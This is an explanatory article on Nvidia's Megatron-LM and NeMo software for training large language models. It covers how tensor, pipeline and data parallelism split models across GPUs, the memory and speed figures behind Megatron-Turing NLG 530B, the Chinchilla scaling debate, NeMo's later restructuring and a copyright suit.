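# Nvidia's Megatron-LM and NeMo: software for training large AI models

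## Why large models must be split across chips, and how Megatron-LM did it in 2019

Megatron-LM is open-source software that Nvidia released in 2019 for training large language models on many chips at once. Most developers train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the main maker of these chips. Nvidia later extracted a reusable library, Megatron-Core, from the Megatron-LM code. NeMo, Nvidia's wider toolkit for building models, uses that library for its largest jobs.

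In 2019, a single GPU didn't have enough memory to hold a model with much more than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) along with everything else that training has to store. Megatron-LM therefore divides the model among several GPUs, using a method that Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) described in *Megatron-LM*.

### What training keeps in memory

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers with identical structure. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block mixes information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted average over the other tokens. Several separate units called heads do this in parallel. The other block, a two-layer network, processes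 each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix. Nearly all of a large transformer's parameters are entries in the matrices of these two blocks.

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers, and the software computes the loss, which measures how far the predictions were from the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate and direction in which the loss would change if that parameter increased. An optimizer then adjusts each parameter slightly. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

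All of this takes up far more room than the parameters alone. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, count 20 bytes per parameter:

(2 + 4) for weights + (2 + 4) for gradients + (4 + 4) for Adam's averages = 20 bytes

The 2-byte copies are 16-bit numbers, which GPUs multiply quickly. The 4-byte copies are 32-bit numbers, which the optimizer needs for numerical stability. For a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the largest that Shoeybi and colleagues trained, the total is 166 gigabytes (GB). They used Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, so five GPUs could not have held it all.

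Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses to compute gradients. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model of only 1.5 billion parameters needed about 60 GB for activations with a batch of 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens each. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them during the backward pass cut this to about 8 GB but increased computation by a third. Megatron-LM uses the same technique.

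The number of bytes per parameter depends on the training recipe. Rajbhandari and colleagues leave out the 32-bit copy of the gradients and count 16 bytes, or 133 GB for the 8.3-billion-parameter model. They found that ordinary training ran out of memory on a 32 GB GPU above 1.4 billion parameters. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cut the count from 16 bytes to 7, or to 5 if the software discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. At 7 bytes, the 8.3-billion-parameter model would take 58 GB, which is too much for a V100 but could fit on a single 80 GB GPU.

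### Three ways to divide the work

The oldest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU, or every group of GPUs, holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the GPUs sum their gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that gives every GPU the total, so that all copies change in the same way. Data parallelism makes training faster, but because each copy is complete, it doesn't help fit a model that is too big for one GPU's memory.

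Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs and passes data from one GPU to the next. To keep more than one GPU busy at once, the software splits each batch into microbatches and sends them through in sequence. Some GPUs are still idle while the pipeline fills and empties, and this idle time is called the pipeline bubble.

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer, so that all GPUs in a group work on the same layer at once. The 2019 version of Megatron-LM used tensor parallelism to fit the model in memory and data parallelism to speed up training. In the conference talk *Training Multi-Billion Parameter Language Models Using Megatron*, Shoeybi (2020) gave four reasons for preferring tensor parallelism to a pipeline: it is much simpler to program, it divides the work evenly, it doesn't need large batches to limit the idle time known as a pipeline bubble,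 and transformers have matrices large enough to split efficiently. Shoeybi also noted that tensor parallelism requires more communication between GPUs and that each GPU does less arithmetic for every byte it fetches from memory.

### Splitting a layer

Take the two-layer network first, with two GPUs. Let X be the input, with one row per token, and A and B the two weight matrices. The block computes

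Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB.

GeLU is the "simple curve" mentioned above. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero.

One could cut A by rows, giving the top half A₁ to one GPU and the bottom half A₂ to the other, with X cut by columns to match. Each GPU then holds a partial sum for every entry of the result, since XA = X₁A₁ + X₂A₂. Because GeLU is non-linear, the GPUs have to exchange and add these partial sums before applying it, which forces communication in the middle of the block. For example, if an entry's partial sums are 2 and −2, the correct output is GeLU(0) = 0. Applying GeLU on each GPU first and adding afterwards would give GeLU(2) + GeLU(−2), which is about 1.91.

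Shoeybi and colleagues split A by columns instead. Each GPU holds all of X and half of A's columns, so it computes half of the entries of XA in full. GeLU acts on one entry at a time, so each GPU can apply it immediately to get half of Y's columns, Y₁ or Y₂. They then split B by rows. The GPU with Y₁ needs only the top half of B, B₁, and the GPU with Y₂ needs only the bottom half, B₂, so each can do its multiplication without data from the other. One all-reduce then computes the sum Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂. The row split works here because no non-linear function comes between the multiplication and the sum.

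The attention block is even easier to split, because its heads do not depend on one another. Each head has its own columns in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values (the three vectors from which attention computes its weighted averages), and the software gives whole heads to each GPU. The trained 8.3-billion-parameter model had 24 heads and used eight GPUs per copy, so each GPU held three heads. The software splits the matrix that then combines the heads by rows, as it does B, and a second all-reduce adds the results.

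The code implements this with two operators, f and g, each a few lines of Python. The g operator, at the end of each block, performs the all-reduce just described in the forward pass and passes the gradient through unchanged in the backward pass. The f operator, at the start of each block, does nothing in the forward pass and performs an all-reduce in the backward pass. This all-reduce is needed because every GPU used the same X, so the gradient for X is the sum of what each GPU contributes. With two blocks per layer, the method requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 288 in total for a model of 72 layers.

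Some operations in a layer are too small to be worth dividing, such as layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard range. Every GPU repeats these operations, which is faster than computing them on one GPU and sending the result to the others. Dropout sets random entries to zero during training. The GPUs must zero the same entries where they repeat the same work but different entries inside the split regions, so each GPU runs two random-number generators with different seeds.

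The last matrix of the model turns each vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Shoeybi and colleagues followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They padded it to 51,200, which splits evenly into eight parts of a size that suits the hardware, and gave each GPU one part. The same matrix serves as the lookup table at the model's input, where splitting it requires one more all-reduce. Collecting all the scores on every GPU would require a lot of communication, about 419 million numbers for eight sequences of 1,024 tokens. But the loss for a token depends only on the score of the correct token and on a sum over all the scores, and each GPU can compute its own share of that sum. Megatron-LM therefore fuses the last multiplication with the loss, which reduces what the GPUs exchange from one number per token per vocabulary entry to on the order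 of one number per token.

### GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow

Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues at Google had already split transformers this way in *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018). They divided the inner width of the two-layer network, the attention heads and the vocabulary, with all-reduces in the same places. They trained a model of 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours on 512 cores of Google's TPU chips, and on their largest models the chips ran at over half their peak speed. Nvidia's project page, *MegatronLM*, calls its approach "conceptually similar" to Mesh-TensorFlow.

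Megatron-LM left less work to the user than Mesh-TensorFlow did. Mesh-TensorFlow is a separate language in which the user writes the model, names every dimension of every matrix, and declares which dimensions to split across which chips. The library then translates this into a program for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. This approach is more general than Megatron-LM's, but the user has to rewrite the model. Megatron-LM needs no new compiler. It starts from an ordinary transformer in PyTorch, Facebook's rival framework, and inserts a few operations that call NCCL, Nvidia's existing library for communication between GPUs.

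GPipe, also from Google, is a pipeline system. Huang, Cheng and colleagues explain in *GPipe* (2018) that the user describes the model as a sequence of layers and chooses the number of partitions and microbatches, and the software does the rest. Chips exchange data only at the boundaries between partitions, so slow connections hardly matter. On GPUs without fast links, a 24-layer transformer trained 3.3 times as fast on eight GPUs as on two. But each layer has to fit on one chip. GPipe was also part of Lingvo, a TensorFlow framework, and *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) noted that few examples of its use were available.

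The software barrier, at least, was temporary, because by April 2020 *torchgpipe* (2020) had brought GPipe's method to PyTorch. In exchange for its simplicity, Megatron-LM supported only a limited set of operators and models, as Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out at the time. Shoeybi's talk lists "only support transformer-based model" among the project's goals, so the limit was deliberate. Megatron-LM was very useful to anyone who already had a transformer in PyTorch, but it didn't help with other kinds of network.

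### The 2019 experiments

Shoeybi and colleagues ran their experiments on up to 32 Nvidia DGX-2H servers with 16 V100 GPUs each, 512 GPUs in all. For the 8.3-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs in one server held one copy, and 64 such groups trained in data parallel. GPUs 1 to 8 exchanged activations, while GPUs 1, 9, 17 and so on up to 505, which held the same slice of the model, summed their gradients.

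Shoeybi and colleagues measured speed against a single V100 training a 1.2-billion-parameter model, about the largest that fits. That GPU sustained 39 TFLOP/s (trillions of arithmetic operations per second), or 30% of its theoretical peak. The 512 GPUs together sustained 15.1 petaFLOP/s, which is about 29.5 TFLOP/s each, or 76% of the single GPU's speed. The detailed scaling study in the same paper reports a slightly lower 74%, compared with 77% for eight GPUs using tensor parallelism alone. Most of the loss therefore comes from splitting the layers, and adding 64-way data parallelism lowered the figure by only three more points. Speed also depends on the model's shape. The appendix reports 82% with 16 attention heads and 77% with 32, since more heads mean smaller matrices.

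An efficiency of 76% is good for a model that could not otherwise run, but it doesn't mean that splitting a small model across more GPUs will speed it up as efficiently. When the team kept the model at 1.2 billion parameters, two GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, and eight were only 2.98 times as fast.

They then trained three GPT-2-style models on the same 174 GB of text, each for 300,000 steps. The training times below are calculated from the reported time per pass through the data.

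| Parameters | GPUs | Training time | WikiText103 perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 64 | 3.8 days | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| 2.5 billion | 128 | 9.9 days | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| 8.3 billion | 512 | 9.2 days | 10.81 | 66.51% |
| Previous best | | | 15.79 | 63.24% |

WikiText103 tests a model on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 10.81 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eleven equally likely words. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage of four or five sentences. The 8.3-billion-parameter model set records on both. The comparison with earlier records mixes the effects of size and training data, so the first three rows are better evidence that size helped. Leaked test text probably doesn't explain the results, because the team removed the WikiText103 test articles from its training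 data. The remaining overlap in eight-token sequences was at most 10.8%, close to the 9.09% between the benchmark's own training and test sets.

The final version of the paper, from March 2020, adds a finding about BERT, Google's transformer for understanding text. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse when they made it larger than 336 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues found that the problem came from the order of two operations. In the original design, layer normalization comes after the residual connection, the shortcut that adds a block's input to its output. They moved the normalization to the block's input, so that the shortcut bypasses it. Training became stable, and accuracy now rose with size. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, models of 336 million, 1.3 billion and 3.9 billion parameters scored 83.0%, 87.3% and 89.5%. An earlier model with the same configuration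 as the 1.3-billion-parameter one had done worse than the 336-million-parameter BERT. An ensemble of the largest models reached 90.9%, against a previous best of 89.4%.

### Why the method stops at the edge of a server

The computation must wait for each of the 288 all-reduces to finish, and with eight sequences of 1,024 tokens, each all-reduce sums about 25 million numbers. This is practical only over very fast connections. Inside a DGX-2H, Nvidia's NVLink connections carried 300 GB per second between GPUs. The connections between servers carried 100 GB per second, which all 16 GPUs in a server had to share.

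Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model with Megatron-LM across two servers and saw about 5 TFLOP/s per V100, less than 5% of the peak. They were promoting a competing method from Microsoft, but Nvidia's engineers came to much the same conclusion. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the limit at about 20 billion parameters on newer servers with eight 80 GB GPUs. Above that size, they wrote, the all-reduces have to use the slower links between servers, and the slices of each matrix can become too small to keep a GPU busy.

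The problem appears sooner on cheaper hardware. *Oases* (2023) measured how efficiently Megatron-LM used clusters of Nvidia's 3090 cards, with and without NVLink. Efficiency was 4 to 28 percentage points lower without NVLink for all seven models. NVLink's speed has risen from 600 GB per second per GPU on the A100 to 1,800 on the B200, but tensor parallelism still depends on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts eight-way tensor parallelism at 10 to 30 times slower on servers whose GPUs communicate over PCIe, and advises against splitting a layer over more than two GPUs on such servers.

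Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that a model with more than 16 billion parameters would need more memory than the 16 GPUs of one DGX-2H have. For such models, they suggested combining tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across GPUs, with pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different GPUs.

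## Scaling to thousands of GPUs and the 530-billion-parameter model, 2021-2022

In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues added pipeline parallelism to Megatron-LM and worked out how to combine it with tensor and data parallelism. With t-way tensor parallelism, p pipeline stages and d copies of the model, the job needs

n = p × t × d

Many combinations of pipeline, tensor and data parallelism use the same number of GPUs, but they differ a lot in speed. In tests, a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the training speed, even on a cluster with fast links between servers.

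### Pipeline schedules and the bubble

Every microbatch in a batch has to use the same version of the parameters. The pipeline therefore has to empty before the optimizer changes them, and then fill again. Suppose that a batch contains m microbatches and that each stage needs time F for a forward pass and B for a backward pass. A stage that never waited would finish the batch in m(F + B). In practice each GPU also stands idle for p − 1 forward passes and p − 1 backward passes, so the idle time as a fraction of the useful time is

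(p − 1)(F + B) / m(F + B) = (p − 1)/m.

With four stages and eight microbatches, the bubble is 3/8, or 37.5%. With 64 microbatches it is under 5%.

GPipe's schedule needs more memory as m grows. It runs the forward passes for the whole batch before the first backward pass, so each stage must keep activations for all m microbatches. Narayanan and colleagues instead used one-forward-one-backward (1F1B), a schedule from an earlier research system called PipeDream. After a short warm-up, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one microbatch and a backward pass for an earlier one, then frees the earlier one's activations. At most p microbatches are in progress at any time. The bubble is the same size as in GPipe, but adding microbatches no longer takes more memory.

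They also devised an interleaved version with a smaller bubble. With 16 layers and four GPUs, the ordinary layout gives layers 1 to 4 to the first GPU. The interleaved layout gives it layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, the second GPU gets 3, 4, 11 and 12, and so on, so each microbatch passes through all four GPUs twice. Each visit takes half as long, and the pipeline fills and empties in half the time. If each GPU holds v separate groups of layers, the bubble becomes

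(1/v) × (p − 1)/m.

In exchange, the GPUs send v times as much data along the pipeline, and m must be a multiple of p. The interleaved schedule raised speed by up to 10%. The advantage shrinks as batches grow, because the ordinary bubble gets smaller while the extra communication increases.

### Why tensor parallelism stays inside a server

If a microbatch contains b sequences of s tokens, and each token's vector has h entries, one layer passes bsh numbers to the next. Between two pipeline stages, the GPUs send bsh numbers forward and a gradient of the same size back, or 2bsh in total.

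Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces in each layer, each over bsh numbers. With the usual algorithm, each GPU handles 8bsh(t − 1)/t numbers per layer, or 7bsh when t = 8. Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter layout splits 105 layers into 35 stages of three, so each GPU handles 21bsh of tensor-parallel traffic per microbatch, about ten times the pipeline's 2bsh.

For that model, s is 2,048 and h is 20,480. With one sequence per microbatch and 16-bit numbers, bsh is 84 megabytes, so the tensor-parallel traffic is about 1.8 GB. Servers with eight A100s have one InfiniBand network card per GPU, and each card carries 25 GB per second. If the eight GPUs that share a layer were in different servers, the exchange would take about 70 milliseconds, on top of roughly 190 milliseconds of arithmetic. NVLink, which connects GPUs within a server, is more than ten times as fast as InfiniBand. Narayanan and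 colleagues therefore recommend tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server, and pipeline parallelism between servers. They also found that a model of about 162 billion parameters on 64 GPUs trained fastest with eight-way tensor parallelism, which matched the number of GPUs in each server.

Data parallelism communicates less often than tensor parallelism, since the copies sum their gradients only once per batch. It also shortens the pipeline, because with n fixed, more copies leave fewer GPUs for each copy. The second recommendation is to make t × p just large enough for the model to fit in memory and to use the remaining GPUs for more copies.

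Combining the methods also made it possible to reduce traffic between servers. After an all-reduce, the eight GPUs in a server all hold the same output, and a simple pipeline would send it to the next server eight times. Megatron-LM instead has each GPU send a different eighth through its own network card, and the receiving GPUs reassemble the whole over NVLink. With the interleaved schedule, this made training a 175-billion-parameter model up to 11% faster.

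### One trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs

Narayanan and colleagues tested ten model sizes on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer. The smallest model had 1.7 billion parameters and ran on 32 A100s at 137 TFLOP/s each, or 44% of their theoretical peak. The largest had just over a trillion parameters and ran on 3,072 A100s in six copies, each split with eight-way tensor parallelism and 64 pipeline stages. Each GPU sustained 163 TFLOP/s, 52% of the peak, for a total of 502 petaFLOP/s. Speed per GPU rose with model size because larger matrices keep a GPU busier.

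The 52% figure includes the operations used to recompute activations. Recomputation adds a third to the arithmetic, so it made up a quarter of the counted operations. Without it, the figure would be about 39%.

The team timed training steps and did not train the model to the end. For T tokens, P parameters and X operations per second on each of n GPUs, they estimated the full training time as

8TP/(nX).

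Assuming 450 billion tokens, this gives 84 days. The number of tokens later turned out to matter a great deal.

### ZeRO and DeepSpeed

The main alternative was the Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO), developed by Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft. It removes data parallelism's duplicate storage in three cumulative stages. The first stage divides the optimizer data among the GPUs, the second also divides the gradients, and the third (ZeRO-3) also divides the parameters. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, the three stages reduce the memory per GPU from 120 GB to 31, 17 and 1.9 GB respectively.

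ZeRO-3 splits the storage of a model across GPUs, but each GPU still computes whole layers, collecting each layer's parameters from the other GPUs shortly before it needs them. Unlike tensor parallelism, it therefore doesn't require users to rewrite the model, but it needs 50% more communication than ordinary data parallelism. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) adapts the method to the Frontier supercomputer.

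Narayanan and colleagues compared ZeRO-3 with their own combination of parallelism methods in Megatron-LM on models of 175 and 530 billion parameters. At the smallest GPU counts, Megatron-LM was 6% faster on the smaller model and 24% faster on the larger one. When they doubled the number of GPUs and kept the batch size fixed, the lead grew to about 70% for both models. When they doubled it again, from 768 to 1,536 GPUs, the estimated time to train the smaller model on 300 billion tokens stayed at 74 days with ZeRO-3 but fell from 43 to 23 days with Megatron-LM. With a fixed batch size, adding GPUs leaves each one with fewer sequences to process, but under ZeRO-3 each must still collect all the parameters.

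Narayanan and colleagues did not test ZeRO at its best. They ran ZeRO-3 without tensor parallelism and noted that adding it might improve scaling. Rajbhandari and colleagues had themselves proposed that combination for a trillion-parameter model, with 16-way model parallelism inside each server and ZeRO across 64 servers.

Microsoft had also combined all three kinds of parallelism before Nvidia did. *Training a Trillion Parameters with Pipeline Parallelism* (2020) announced that DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source training library, which includes ZeRO, had added pipeline parallelism in September 2020. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* describes a trillion-parameter test on 800 V100s at 47 TFLOP/s each. The test used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism, and Microsoft, like Nvidia, kept it inside the server where possible. Nvidia's advance in 2021 was mainly in speed. Narayanan and colleagues calculated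 that Nvidia's system reached 52% of the GPUs' peak speed, against 36% for Microsoft's. They credit better schedules and fused operations, but also newer GPUs and faster links.

### Megatron-Turing NLG 530B

Microsoft and Nvidia had already used the two packages together for Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on 256 V100s, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World's Largest Transformer Language Model*. In October 2021 they announced a joint model, Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Smith and colleagues called it the largest "monolithic" language model to date, meaning the largest in which every token uses all the parameters.

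Megatron-LM supplied the tensor parallelism inside each server, and DeepSpeed supplied data parallelism and the pipeline parallelism between servers. At 20 bytes per parameter, the training state took more than 10 terabytes. One copy of the model occupied 280 A100s (eight-way tensor parallelism times 35 pipeline stages), so each 80 GB GPU held about 38 GB of that state. Microbatches kept activation memory manageable. Even with recomputation, activations would have taken 16.9 terabytes if the full batch of 1,920 sequences had been processed at once, compared with 8.8 GB for one sequence at a time.

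Smith and colleagues measured the system on 280, 350 and 420 servers with the same total batch size. They express the effect of the bubble as an efficiency, m/(m + p − 1), which is the share of the total time that a GPU spends working. The table applies this formula with p = 35, assuming each microbatch holds one sequence.

| Servers | GPUs | Model copies | Microbatches per copy | Pipeline efficiency | Seconds per batch | TFLOP/s per GPU |
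|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 88% | 60.1 | 126 |
| 350 | 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 85% | 50.2 | 121 |
| 420 | 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 82% | 44.4 | 113 |

With 50% more GPUs, training was only 35% faster. More copies of the model have to share the same batch of 1,920 sequences, so each pipeline gets fewer microbatches and spends a larger share of its time filling and emptying. The resulting idle time, called the pipeline bubble, would by itself lower the speed per GPU from 126 to about 119 TFLOP/s, a little over half of the measured fall. Summing gradients over more copies may account for some of the rest.

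The joint system was also slower than Nvidia's own. Narayanan and colleagues had measured 159 TFLOP/s on 2,240 GPUs for a model of the same shape, with a somewhat larger batch. Nvidia's interleaved schedule probably explains part of the gap, since Megatron-Turing used plain 1F1B.

The model trained on 270 billion tokens drawn from 15 datasets, which held 339 billion in all. Eleven of the datasets were from the Pile, an open collection of books, web pages, scientific papers and code. The team added two snapshots of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), a news collection and a set of stories. They filtered out about 80% of the Common Crawl text with a quality classifier, and removed near-duplicates and passages that overlapped with the test sets. They sampled better sources more often. Training went through Wikipedia 3.2 times, for example, but covered only about half of each Common Crawl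 snapshot.

Smith and colleagues reported record results on LAMBADA, the last-word test, but by small margins: 76.6% against GPT-3's 76.2% without examples in the prompt, and 87.2% against 86.4% with several. The gain was much larger on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where accuracy without examples rose from 60.5% to 78.2%. On RACE-h, a reading test from English exams, the model scored 48%, far below the 91% of a system trained specifically for the task. On HANS, which tests whether a model follows sentence structure or merely matches words, it scored near chance without examples (52%) and 73% with several, while the much smaller GPT-2 stayed near chance throughout.

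The team took no measures to reduce bias in the model and found a lot of it. The model rated male words as more likely than female ones in sentences about 78% of the 323 occupations tested. The frequent adjectives that distinguished its descriptions of Black people included "lazy" and "immoral", and the words around those descriptions were more negative than for Asian or white people. Smith and colleagues called the results on ethnicity "clearly unacceptable for deployment" and wrote that nobody should deploy the model without countermeasures.

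In November 2021, Nvidia offered customers scripts, code and an untrained 530-billion-parameter model that they could train themselves, according to VentureBeat's *nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021). By September 2022, it was preparing early access to a trained version, Megatron 530B, through a cloud service, insideHPC's *NVIDIA Launches Large Language Model Cloud Services* (2022) reported.

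### Less recomputation

Full recomputation added 30-40% to training time. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) describes two changes to Megatron-LM that removed most of this extra time. The first, sequence parallelism, takes operations that every GPU in a group had repeated, such as layer normalization, and divides them by token position, so each GPU stores only its share of their activations. This moves no more data than before, because it performs the two steps of an all-reduce (summing the pieces, then collecting them) at different points in the layer. The second, selective recomputation, discards only the activations inside attention, which take up a lot of memory but need little computation to recreate. For Megatron-Turing, this saves 65% of activation memory for 1.6% more arithmetic. Together, the changes cut activation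 memory to about a fifth. On 2,240 A100s, a 530-billion-parameter model trained 29% faster than with full recomputation, and useful arithmetic rose from 42.1% to 54.2% of the peak. These percentages exclude recomputation, unlike the 52% reported in 2021.

### Chinchilla and the case for size

Smith and colleagues presented Megatron-Turing's small number of training tokens as a strength when they announced the model, taking it as a sign that larger models learn faster. Five months later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) argued that models of this kind were far too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

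Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed compute budget allows a bigger model or more data. Earlier work at OpenAI had suggested using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that parameters and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attribute much of the difference to the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps). The earlier study used one learning-rate schedule for all its models, which made shorter training runs look worse than they were.

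They tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Megatron-Turing was trained on about half a token per parameter. By the 6ND formula, training Chinchilla took about a third less compute than training Megatron-Turing. The scores below are accuracies without examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing (530 billion) | Chinchilla (70 billion) |
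|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word) | 76.2% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.5% | 78.2% | 83.7% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0% | 82.0% | 81.8% |

Most of Chinchilla's margins over Megatron-Turing are small, and the two models also differ in training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Gopher, an earlier 280-billion-parameter model, is a better comparison because it had nearly the same design, data sources and compute budget as Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. These were the only two large runs that Hoffmann and colleagues could compare, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt at replication, disputes the confidence intervals they reported. Even so, Chinchilla matched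 or beat Megatron-Turing on nearly every shared test with less than a seventh of its parameters, and it took much less compute to run.

After this it was hard to justify adding parameters while leaving the data at around 300 billion tokens. Very large models could still make sense, but they needed far more data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of 520 billion parameters should train on 11 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as Megatron-Turing was trained on. Many later developers have gone further and trained small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model costs less to use, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

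For Megatron-LM, this made training speed more important than the size of the largest model it could hold. Nvidia had estimated that 3,072 GPUs could train a trillion-parameter model in 84 days, assuming 450 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for a model of that size is 21.2 trillion tokens, which would have taken the same GPUs almost 11 years.

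## NeMo, Megatron-Core and the move to mixture-of-experts models, 2019-2026

NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for customers who want to build their own models, began separately from Megatron-LM. *NeMo* (Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues, 2019) described a way to assemble AI applications from ready-made parts called neural modules, which gave the toolkit its name. A module is a part of a network, such as an encoder or a loss function, and usually contains several layers. The first release had modules for speech recognition and for language processing, including translation and the language model BERT.

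Each NeMo module declares what its inputs and outputs mean and the order of their dimensions. For example, one developer's encoder might output numbers ordered by time, batch and channel, while another's decoder expects batch, time and channel. An ordinary framework may run this combination without an error, but the model then fails to learn. NeMo compares the declarations when the user connects the modules, so it catches the mismatch before training starts.

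The translation model in the 2019 NeMo paper was trained on one machine with eight GPUs, a far smaller scale than Megatron-LM's. Nvidia later built Megatron's methods into NeMo for large language models, under the name NeMo Megatron.

### Megatron-Core

In January 2024, Nvidia announced that it had moved the central parts of Megatron-LM into a library, Megatron-Core. The project page, *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core*, describes the library as building blocks for people who write their own training software. The library contains transformer layers, optimizers and code for each kind of parallelism. Megatron-LM is now an example built on the library, with training scripts for research teams.

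The same page gives speeds for ordinary transformers on H100 GPUs, the generation after the A100. In tests of up to 462 billion parameters and 6,144 GPUs, useful arithmetic as a share of the theoretical peak rose from 41% for the smallest model to 47-48% for the largest. Nvidia also ran a GPT-3-sized model on increasing numbers of GPUs with a fixed batch of 1,152 sequences. The share fell from 47% on 96 GPUs to 42% on 4,608, so 48 times as many GPUs gave about 43 times the speed. Megatron-Turing had also lost about a tenth of its speed per GPU, but with only 50% more GPUs.

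Megatron-LM's code had been public since 2019, but Nvidia did not move development of Megatron-Core to GitHub until December 2025. Since then, outsiders have been able to follow the daily work and automated tests as well as the releases.

### NeMo 2.0 and its break-up

NeMo changed more abruptly. Nvidia's *Changelog* shows that release 24.05, numbered for May 2024, put language, image and speech models into a single container (a package with all the software a job needs). NeMo 2.0 followed later that year with a new programming interface and NeMo Run, a new library for launching experiments. While Nvidia was still moving features to NeMo 2.0, it sent users to the older documentation for anything the new version lacked.

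In April 2025, Nvidia deprecated NeMo 1.x with release 25.04, meaning it would stop developing that version, and "strongly" encouraged users to move to 2.x. Five months later, in the notes for release 25.09, Nvidia announced that NeMo 2 would be deprecated from 25.11, about seven months after it had advised users to adopt it.

The deprecation in 25.11 applied to language models but not to speech. Nvidia's *Software Component Versions* lists the old NeMo package in that release as "NeMo Speech 2.6.0". In the release notes for version 2.6.0, Nvidia deprecated all non-speech collections of NeMo 2.0, said it would remove them in a later release, and directed their users to a new library, Megatron-Bridge.

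Nvidia says it broke up NeMo because version 2.0 was "monolithic", so users had trouble finding what they needed and the containers grew too large. Nvidia also cites NeMo 2.0's reliance on PyTorch Lightning, an outside package that runs the training loop. Lightning supplied many ready-made functions but made the loop hard to customize. The new language-model libraries use plain PyTorch loops instead, while NeMo Speech still uses Lightning.

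NeMo was also slow to support new models. Developers usually publish open models in the format used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. Before NeMo could train such a model, engineers had to rebuild it from Megatron-Core's parts and check the results, as Nvidia explained when it introduced AutoModel. AutoModel loads the Hugging Face version directly and trains it with PyTorch's own tools.

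Nvidia now recommends AutoModel for jobs on up to about 1,000 GPUs and Megatron-Bridge, which runs on Megatron-Core, for larger ones. This threshold is only a guide, and Nvidia's fastest runs of 2026 used Megatron-Core on 256 GPUs. Megatron-Bridge also converts models between the Hugging Face and Megatron formats. NeMo RL covers reinforcement learning at both scales and can use either PyTorch or Megatron-Core. Here the model generates answers, the software scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely.

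### The copyright suit

Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, are suing Nvidia over models and tools from the NeMo Megatron period. They allege that Nvidia trained several models, including the small Megatron 345M, on pirated copies of their books. According to *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, they also object to NeMo Megatron scripts that let customers download and prepare the Pile, the text collection that supplied much of Megatron-Turing's training data.

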